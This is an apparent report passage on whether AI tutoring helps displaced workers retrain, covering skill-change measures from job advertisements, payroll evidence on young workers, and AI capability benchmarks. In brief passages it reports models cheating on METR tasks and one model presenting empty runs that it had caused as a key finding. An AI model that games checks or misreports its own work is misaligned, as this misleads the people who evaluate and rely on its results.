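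Evidence from the 1980s makes obsolescence a more plausible cause. Using old newspaper job advertisements, Deming and Noray found that skill requirements in science and technology jobs changed much faster while personal computers were spreading. The premium for young workers over older ones in those jobs rose from near zero in the mid-1970s to 24 percent in the mid-1980s, then fell to 8 percent in the late 1990s as change slowed.

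Fast change has one advantage for a worker who retrains at 45. In a slow-changing trade, she competes with people her age with 20 years of accumulated learning. In a fast-changing one like computer support, much of what they learned is out of date, so she starts less far behind. But she will have to keep learning to keep up. An AI tutor that only gets her through the initial course raises H, or lets her reach the same H sooner. If she can also use it at work to learn each new system as it arrives, it raises a, and the gain from the course lasts longer.

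### The education trap

Deming and Noray take the pace of change as given. Peterson adds a reason why training might shift towards the skills that lose value fastest. In his model, a planner divides students' time between two skills. Skill A is routine cognitive work, which AI both helps to teach and devalues. Skill B is something like negotiation or critical thinking, which AI does less to teach and does not devalue.

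A "naive" planner sees that students now learn A faster but values both skills at wages from an earlier date. An "informed" planner sees the same improvement in teaching and also foresees the fall in A's wage. The mismatch is the difference between the shares of study time the two planners give to A. It starts at zero, when the old wages are still correct, and grows as AI spreads, because the naive planner keeps giving A more time while the informed planner gives it less.

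Suppose, using invented numbers, that skill grows with the square root of study time, both skills pay equally, and each planner starts with 50 of 100 hours on A. AI then makes each hour spent on A teach 25 percent more, so the naive planner moves to 61 hours. If A's wage will fall by 40 percent, the informed planner cuts A to 36 hours, and the mismatch is 25 hours. If the wage will fall by only 10 percent, the informed planner also adds time, reaching 56 hours, because the better teaching outweighs the lower pay. At a wage fall of 20 percent, the two effects cancel and the informed planner stays at 50 hours.

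Peterson rules out that milder case by assuming that the loss at work always outweighs the gain in teaching. His proof that the informed planner teaches less of A holds only under that assumption. More generally, a planner who ignores falling wages will teach too much of A. Whether AI should make schools teach less of A than before depends on the size of the two effects, which the model cannot determine.

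The naive planner may have good reasons for being shortsighted, since schools are judged on this year's test results and nobody publishes reliable forecasts of what a skill will pay in ten years. Peterson adds that even a school with perfect wage forecasts would neglect qualities such as persistence if its targets left them out. He assumes that educational AI weakens these qualities by removing some of the struggle that builds them, and that a school that ignores this loss will adopt too much of the technology.

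An extension of the model concerns how far to take a skill. Here AI creates three levels of pay:

- Basic literacy in A keeps some value, because people need it to direct AI tools and notice when the output looks wrong.
- Intermediate skill earns no more than basic literacy, because AI does the same work directly.
- Advanced expertise earns a large premium, at least for a time.

The informed planner never aims for the middle level, because it takes longer to reach than the basic level and pays no better. She either stops at the basics and spends the remaining time on B, or continues to expertise if the premium is worth more than the B students would give up. The naive planner believes that every additional unit of skill pays the same, so she may leave a whole class at the middle level. The mismatch no longer has to grow steadily, because the informed planner may suddenly switch between basics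 and expertise, for instance when the expert wage falls.

This danger may be greater for adult retraining than for schools, although Peterson writes about schools. Workshift reports that the courses in Anthropic's review took six months on average and prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician and welder. If AI takes over the standard faults in computer support, a course of that length may leave the clerk at the middle level. A faster tutor could worsen the trap by making the middle level quicker to reach, or it could help her escape by bringing expertise within reach. If expertise takes three years, few displaced workers can train for that long, but some could manage 18 months if a tutor halved the time.

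A displaced worker usually chooses her own course, but she may make the same mistake as a planner if she chooses by current wages and how quickly she can finish. Peterson recommends publishing wage forecasts as a range of scenarios, so that people don't mistake them for certainties. That seems sensible, though wage forecasts have a poor record.

### The pilot survey

All of this assumes that AI is best at teaching the skills it is most likely to replace. Peterson tested this assumption with a small survey, in which twenty educators each rated eight skills on how much AI would improve the efficiency of teaching them. The survey covered 90 skills in total, mostly from the US government's occupational database. Peterson then had six language models compare pairs of skills and choose the one more exposed to AI at work over the next five to ten years, and combined their answers into an index.

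The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.377, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.251 to 0.486. This means that, excluding ties, the skill educators thought AI would teach better was also the more exposed one in about 69 percent of pairs. Both ratings were higher for "closed" skills, which follow a procedure and have checkable answers, than for "open" ones such as critical thinking. This supports the plausible explanation that checkable answers make it easier both to mark a student's work and to train a machine to do the same work.

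But the evidence is weak. The educators were a convenience sample, and their 152 ratings covered 90 skills, fewer than two per skill. Both measures record expectations, so the correlation might only show that the educators' and language models' ratings reflect the same assumptions about what AI is good at. The index also doesn't isolate replacement. The models were instructed to consider time savings and quality improvements, and to count both AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them. A skill could therefore score high because AI makes people who have it more productive, which might raise their pay. Peterson calls the findings suggestive and uses them only to motivate the theoretical model.

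### Whether AI can do whatever it can teach

A stronger version of Peterson's assumption is that AI can do anything it can teach. If so, every skill learned from an AI tutor would already be obsolete, or would become obsolete once employers used AI for the work. The idea is somewhat plausible, since a chatbot that can explain each step of a network repair has much of a technician's knowledge.

But teaching a task can be easier than doing it. When a tutor sets the clerk a simulated laptop with a fault it created, it only has to judge whether her steps lead towards a known answer. With a real laptop, nobody knows the answer in advance, and someone may have to inspect the equipment in person to find it.

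People often use AI to learn how to do work that the AI does not do for them. *Working with AI* (2025) examined conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and separated the work activities users wanted help with from those the AI performed. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets did not overlap, and most of what the AI did was communicate and explain. For example, a user might want to repair a printer, and the AI would give instructions. This is partly because Copilot was a chatbot and could only talk. Newer AI agents can operate software, so they can do some of the computer work that a chatbot could only explain.

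Surgery is a clearer counterexample. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, 97 medical trainees practised removing simulated brain tumours for 90 minutes. They were randomly assigned to live AI feedback, in-person expert instruction or no live feedback. The AI group scored higher than both others on a composite measure of performance, but experts who did not know the trainees' groups rated its technique about the same as that of the instructor's group. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of four studies with 268 participants, found a small advantage for AI tutoring in expert ratings of technique, with low certainty. The software in these studies could teach surgical technique but could not operate on a patient. However, the trainees were already in medicine, and they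 learned one part of a job that takes many years to enter.

Much other physical work is also beyond current AI. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and mechanics, have almost no tasks for which people use Anthropic's Claude, according to a study by the company's economists summarised by the business blog Digital Applied (2026). An AI tutor can explain how brakes work, but an apprentice mechanic still needs a car, tools and someone to stop her from making a dangerous mistake. AI's inability to do this physical work therefore protects such jobs but also limits how much an AI tutor can speed up training for them, unless someone builds a simulator as good as the surgeons'.

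Licensed work involves a similar trade-off. Where the law requires a qualified nurse, the job remains even if AI can answer the exam questions. But licensing rules may also require a fixed number of supervised hours, which no tutor can shorten. In interpersonal work, AI can play an angry customer for a clerk to practise calming down, yet some customers will still want to deal with a person. The educators in Peterson's survey expected AI to be less effective at teaching qualities such as perseverance and ethical reasoning. If they are right, some of the more durable skills will also be slower to teach.

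A worker may also profit from a skill that AI has mastered, because someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it, partly because the experts who can check it are scarce and expensive. This should make their knowledge more valuable. But the paper also predicts that companies will respond by using a lot of unchecked AI output, in which case the value of checking won't create jobs.

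Better checking software can reduce the value of this expertise too. Suppose an AI handling support requests makes 50 errors a month, and each costs $200. Software catches 30 of them, and a trained technician catches 15 of the remaining 20, which saves $3,000 a month. If better software catches 45 and the technician still finds three-quarters of the rest, she saves only $750, so the same knowledge is worth a quarter as much. In the model of *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a better automatic checker reduces investment in human expertise whenever the checker already finds at least half of the errors without expert help.

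Workers also need practice to stay able to check AI's work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats human skill as a reserve for when AI fails, and one that reliance on AI can erode. A technician who used to learn from hundreds of routine faults may now see only the few that the software passes on to her. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests replacing that lost practice with simulations, independent diagnosis and designed exercises. It also warns that neither course hours nor a requirement to click "approve" shows that anyone has learned to find errors. A tutor like Sherlock could supply such exercises even in a field where AI does most of the daily work, though the employer would still have to pay for the hours the technician spends practising.

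## Job advertisements and payrolls: how fast demand for skills is changing

Whether a course is worth taking depends on how fast employers' needs change. Researchers measure how much an occupation's skills have changed by comparing what employers ask for in job advertisements from different years. Payroll records show whether employers hired anyone, which advertisements cannot show.

### How to count changes in skills

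The usual measure comes from Deming and Noray. For each occupation, they calculate the share of advertisements that request each skill in an earlier and a later year. They then add up the differences, treating rises and falls alike:

skill change = sum over all skills of |later share − earlier share|

Suppose advertisements for computer support technicians mention only three skills:

| Skill | Earlier share | Later share | Difference |
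|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone support | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Hardware repair | 40% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Supervising AI support software | 0% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Skill change | | | 0.50 |

If telephone support had instead risen to 70 percent and hardware repair to 55 percent, the sum would still be 0.50, even though employers would be asking for every skill more often than before. Deming and Noray reduce the score when advertisements list more skills than they used to, which would lower it to 0.33 here. A high score therefore shows that employers' requests have changed, but not that workers' existing skills have lost value.

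Deming and Noray compared 2007 with 2019, before chatbots could do much office work, using about 22.7 million job advertisements collected by Burning Glass Technologies (now part of Lightcast). The average skill-change score was 3.01. The average advertisement lists about nine skills, and replacing all of them would give a score of about 18, so a score of 3 is roughly equivalent to replacing one and a half skills over twelve years. Computer occupations scored 4.8, secretaries and administrative assistants 3.4, schoolteachers 1.6 and drivers 1.3.

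They also counted new skills separately, defining a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent, or at least 20 times rarer, in 2007. When they compared advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation, about 29 percent of the 2019 advertisements listed at least one new skill. The figure was 47 percent in computing and mathematics and under 20 percent in education and law. About a third of all skill turnover came from requests for particular software.

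Fewer skills disappeared. About 16 percent of computing and mathematics advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that had vanished or become at least five times rarer by 2019. One was Adobe Flash, a program for web animation. Demand for Flash fell quickly after Apple announced that it would no longer support the program. But programmers who knew Flash did not lose pay, according to a study by Horton and Tambe that Deming and Noray cite, because they soon learned other skills.

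In computing and engineering, about 41 percent of advertisements asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share was 29 percent for beginners' jobs and 24 percent for jobs requiring at least four years' experience.

### How far apart the old and new skills are

Deming and Noray's measure treats all skills as equally different. A programmer who switches programming languages gets the same score as a factory worker who has to learn programming. Tong, Wu and Evans (2021), in *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, tried to correct this with 167 million advertisements from the same source. They placed skills on a kind of map, where skills that tend to appear in the same advertisements are close together, and measured how far each of 727 occupations moved on it between 2010 and 2018.

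By Deming and Noray's measure, programmers' skills changed almost three times as much as those of food batchmakers, who make food in large quantities. Measured by distance, the batchmakers' skills changed more, because some advertisements had started to list database skills. Across all occupations, low-skilled jobs changed more than high-skilled ones, whether Tong and colleagues defined skill by pay, education or the number of skills listed.

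To convert distance into learning time, the researchers found pairs of advertisements for the same occupation in which one asked for everything the other did and more, then compared the years of education each required. By this conversion, the food batchmakers needed 51 more days of schooling by 2018, and the programmers needed 11.

These numbers are rough, because the correlation between distance and required education was only 0.15, and required education doesn't measure how long the extra skills take to learn. Advertisements also cover low-skilled jobs less completely. But the idea that distance matters is convincing, and it applies to anyone who changes occupation. The customer service clerk who moves into computer support is like the food batchmaker at first, because much of the material is unlike anything she has done. Once she has learned it, she is more like the programmer, and each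 new system takes less time to learn, so a tutor that shortens the first course may save her more time than one that helps with later updates.

### Newer counts from Lightcast and PwC

*The Speed of Skill Change* (Lightcast, 2025) reports that 32 percent of the average American job's skills changed between 2021 and 2024, but 32 is the average score on an index of how much occupations changed compared with one another, not the percentage of skills that changed. Lightcast starts with changes in how often job advertisements request each skill, and gives more weight to skills that raise pay and that many occupations use. It then adds up the changes for each of 599 occupations and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 100. Computer scientists score 94, and cooks score 7.

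Lightcast also reports that in a quarter of jobs, 75 percent of the skills changed, but only 15 of the 599 occupations in its table score above 75.

Its evidence that change is accelerating is the 2016 to 2021 average of 37, which means that three years have brought nearly as much change as the previous five. This comparison works only if the two indexes use the same scale. Even then, change tends to look faster over short periods because employers' requests fluctuate. If the share of advertisements requesting a skill rises from 20 to 30 percent in one year and returns to 20 percent the next, the one-year change is 10 percentage points and the two-year change is zero.

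Some of the change may also come from the software that reads the advertisements. Lightcast reports that the share of case worker advertisements asking for an environmental skill rose from under 0.5 percent to 53 percent in three years. Case workers help people get social services, so a change in how the software labels words seems more likely than a new need for environmental expertise in half of these jobs.

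The consulting firm PwC applied Deming and Noray's formula to Lightcast's data. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) covers more than a billion advertisements from 27 countries and territories, including 449 million from the United States. It divides occupations into four equal groups by AI exposure, which it measures by comparing what AI can do with the abilities each occupation needs. Between 2019 and 2025, skills changed 2.2 times as much in the most exposed group as in the least exposed.

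The formula again counts added skills as change. In PwC's worked example, one skill rises from 50 to 65 mentions per 100 advertisements and another falls from 30 to 25. The score is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and three-quarters of it comes from growing demand.

PwC also measures from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the 2.2 includes changes that happened during the pandemic. Office jobs were changing faster than manual jobs long before the pandemic. Between 2007 and 2019, computer occupations changed nearly four times as much as driving jobs. The trend since 2023 is better evidence of an effect of AI. By 2023, skills in the most exposed group had changed 25 percent more since 2019 than those in the least exposed group. The difference was 66 percent by 2024 and 116 percent by 2025. An old difference between office and manual work would not by itself explain why the gap grew so quickly.

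PwC also found that in American advertisements for jobs requiring no more than two years' experience, 52 percent of the new skills in the most exposed group had previously appeared mainly in advertisements for experienced workers. In the least exposed group, the figure was 7 percent. These skills include people management and strategic decision-making, which people who retrain are unlikely to learn from a short technical course. However, PwC counts a skill as new if it had more than ten mentions in 2025 and five or fewer in 2019. That threshold is much lower than Deming and Noray's 1,000 appearances, so some of the new skills may only be passing fashions in wording.

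Lightcast and PwC both benefit commercially if employers believe that skills are changing quickly. Lightcast sells labour-market data and advises employers to use such data in planning, while PwC sells advice on reorganising work around AI. That is a reason to check the methods behind their headline numbers, though it doesn't make their counts wrong. The four counts are also less independent than they seem, because they all use advertisements from Lightcast or the company it absorbed.

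### What a half-life of skills would mean

Lightcast's score includes skills that employers want more than before, and it isn't a percentage of skills, so it doesn't support the claim, often made by business writers, that skills have a half-life of about five years. The two would roughly agree if 32 percent of skills became useless every three years, because half would then be gone after 5.4 years.

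Deming and Noray's average score leads to a very different estimate. If employers replace one and a half of every nine remaining original skills every twelve years, replacing half of them takes about 46 years. Neither number is a good estimate of a half-life. They differ so much mainly because one comes from reading an index score as a percentage, and the other from projecting slow change before 2019 over a whole career.

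For a worker deciding whether to retrain, the half-life that matters is the time it takes for a skill's extra pay to fall by half. Advertisements can't show this because they don't record changes in the pay of people who already have the skill. A new ticketing system might appear in every advertisement for computer support, but the clerk could still earn as much as before if she can learn it in a week.

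### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Employers can also advertise jobs that they never fill. AI may have encouraged them to post jobs they have less intention of filling, according to research cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper itself uses records from the American payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

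Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in 2022, there were now about 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, a gap of 19 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

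An earlier version of the study, using data up to July 2025, reported a 13 percent decline. That figure isn't comparable with the 19 percent because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the new measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025. It therefore grew by four percentage points in eleven months, slightly longer than the ten months the clerk in the example needed to train and find a job.

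The decline came from less hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment among young workers fell only in the first group. Base pay changed little in either group, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

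### Rival explanations

Other things happened after 2022. Interest rates had risen, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and many office jobs stayed partly remote. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms reduced the gap only slightly. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for other differences between them:

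| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, cutting the gap roughly in half. With all three adjustments, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. Education may matter this much because something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these explanations. However, the gap also appears among occupations where few workers have degrees, so trouble in the graduate job market can't explain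 all of it.

Researchers also still disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weaker employment. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss that study, but when they applied a similar method to payroll data, the link with AI remained.

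Some of the decline also reversed an earlier boom. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers grew about 13 points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 points of that fall had returned relative employment to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came over the following three years and more, so the end of the boom doesn't explain the whole decline.

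The ADP firms may not represent the country well. They are larger than average, and the main sample includes only firms that survived the whole period. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points at the ADP firms. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that separate government records, sorted by age and industry, show change in the same direction. The decline among young office workers therefore looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the whole country.

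### Evidence from Denmark and the whole workforce

Unlike the American study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) has data on which workplaces had adopted AI chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. All the workers were in exposed occupations, including customer support, IT support and software development. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

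The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out changes larger than 2 percent. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simple explanation that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners.

But Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in December 2024, 18 months before the American data, and many firms have since moved from chatbots to agents that carry out whole tasks. About 40 percent of workers in their comparison group, whose employers neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, had also used one at work. The comparison could also miss effects that spread between firms. If a company that uses AI takes customers from a rival that doesn't, the drop in hiring may occur at the rival. A firm may also hold back on hiring because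 it expects AI to improve.

A broader American analysis also found little change. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* summarises work by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, on the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure hardly changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet were spreading, but this faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

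These results are compatible with the ADP study, which also finds no widespread job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI in 2022. Even the full gap would therefore be about 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. Brookings acknowledges that its method could miss a problem this small that has not yet spread.

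### What this means for older newcomers

The ADP data group workers by age, not by how long they have been in an occupation. A 45-year-old clerk who starts in computer support counts as an experienced worker, although she is a beginner. The finding that experienced workers have kept their jobs is therefore little help in judging whether she could be hired.

If older workers are doing better because of what they know about their occupation, an older worker who retrains for a new one will face much the same hiring problem as a 23-year-old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give some support for this explanation. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and faster for older workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. A course can provide much of the textbook knowledge but little of the practical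 knowledge. However, the pattern for textbook knowledge is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education.

If employers instead value general experience, such as dealing with difficult customers, the clerk would have an advantage over a recent graduate. But in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

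Because the decline comes from reduced hiring, openings for newcomers also shrink by a larger percentage than employment does. For example, an employer with 100 technicians, 30 of whom leave each year, hires 30 replacements to stay at 100. If it wants only 95 next year, it hires 25. Employment falls by 5 percent, but openings fall by 17 percent. A tutor that helps more people finish the course sooner would add to the competition for those openings.

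Humlum and Vestergaard's data are somewhat encouraging. Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation by the end of 2024, most often into IT support and office work, which do not require formal credentials. The earnings of chatbot users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give people access to expertise they would otherwise lack, which might let them do a new job before they have fully learned it. But people who take up new tools early may also be more willing to change jobs, and workers who move usually do so because they have found something better. The comparison also leaves out anyone who tried to move and failed.

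## Capability tests and forecasts: how soon AI will do the tasks people retrain for

Someone starting a course needs to know what AI will be able to do after she finishes it, but job advertisements and payrolls only record what employers have already done. Evidence about future capabilities comes from tests of AI models on work that people do, and from forecasts that extrapolate from the results.

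### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

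chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 1. It completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, 80 percent of those that take 10 hours, and 99 percent of those that take about 24 minutes. An employer who needs near-perfect work could therefore trust this model only with tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour.

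A model that succeeds half the time may always do some tasks and never do others. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A technician whose work resembles the first group might have lost most of it to GPT-5, while one whose work resembles the second would have noticed little change.

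*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's previous estimate for the period since 2023 was 129 days, with a margin from 104 to 158 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). The new figure is inside that margin, so the latest speed-up could be noise.

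If the horizon doubles every d months, then over T months of training it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

For a six-month course and a four-month doubling time, that is 2^1.5, or 2.8. The customer service clerk needed ten months in all, counting her job search, or seven with a tutor that halved the course:

| Doubling time | Six-month course | Seven months, with a tutor | Ten months, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
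| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 3.8 times | 6.9 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 3.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 7 months (the older trend) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |

The tutor gets her into work three months earlier, which is less time than the horizon takes to double even at the fastest rate in the table. The horizon also keeps growing after she is hired.

These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. In it, the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This problem is worse for the newest tasks because METR mostly had to estimate how long people would need for them. Cheating by the models also inflates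 the results. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's previous set, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had scored as successes.

Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If the same holds in computer support, where many requests take a few minutes and others take half an hour, an AI that learned to handle the short ones would soon handle the longer ones too.

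### Why software is a poor guide to nursing or plumbing

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, it has found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

Part of the reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the successful ones, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but it may not be clear until the next day whether a nurse was right to call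 the doctor, and no hospital would let a model practise on thousands of patients.

Task length also matters less in these jobs. A plumber can replace a tap in under an hour, far below a horizon of a week, but a language model cannot do the physical work. A nurse's shift consists mostly of short tasks, which METR would count separately, just as it counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Nurses and plumbers have work because somebody has to be there, use their hands and answer for mistakes, and a longer horizon on software tasks does not change that.

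Office work is closer to what METR tests, but METR's tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. A technician who has worked in the same office for years may fix in ten minutes a problem that would take a newcomer two hours, because she knows that the accounts department's printer fails whenever someone updates the server. AI also does worse on messier tasks, and its scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

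METR's November update included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, which METR called "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' judgement is improving too, but there are too few of these tasks to estimate how fast.

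### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

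Some of the failures would be hard for a non-expert to notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output of the models it was testing so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for one in Epoch's style, although it had seen plenty of examples.

On November 17, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at one task, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their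 first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people.

The result that "no model met the standard on any task" is less reassuring than it sounds, because Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI masters, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The tasks also come from the work of a research organisation, which probably requires more judgement than most of the jobs people enter after a six-month course.

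An employer can also save labour long before a model scores 100 percent. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours. If a model writes a first draft and she spends two hours checking it and three hours fixing it, the task takes half as much of her time. She still has a job, but the employer may not need the second person it was going to hire.

Models score similarly on benchmarks built from other professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which models do using ordinary office software. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5 percent, plus or minus about five points. Mercor's experts write these tasks in advance, so the models don't have to deal with a client who changes the request partway through.

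ORGWorld comes closer to an ordinary day at work by putting models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. Even the best model failed on about three days in ten, which is too often for an employee to keep a job for long. Because the models differ so widely, how much of a job AI can do this year depends heavily on which one the employer buys.

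Companies that build AI report the same unevenness in their own work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but they fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area. The best models succeed about as often on METR tasks that take a working week as OpenAI's agents do on those research tasks.

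In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such figures to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. At an 80 percent success rate, he puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If the horizon for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach the chart's present level in 18 months, which is not much time for someone starting a course now. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly, so the gap has widened since June. He has only a few months of data for this. He also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model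 could reach 80 percent success.

### Forecasts and how they have turned out

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, up from five hours for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week, which is at the top of her range.

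In a September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was OpenAI's own assessment. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Forecasts about jobs are harder to check because, for many, the dates they cover have not passed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. So far, the payroll records show about 11 percent fewer young workers in exposed occupations than in late 2022. That decline is in the direction he predicted, but it would have to be several times faster to reach half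 by May 2030, the end of his five-year range.

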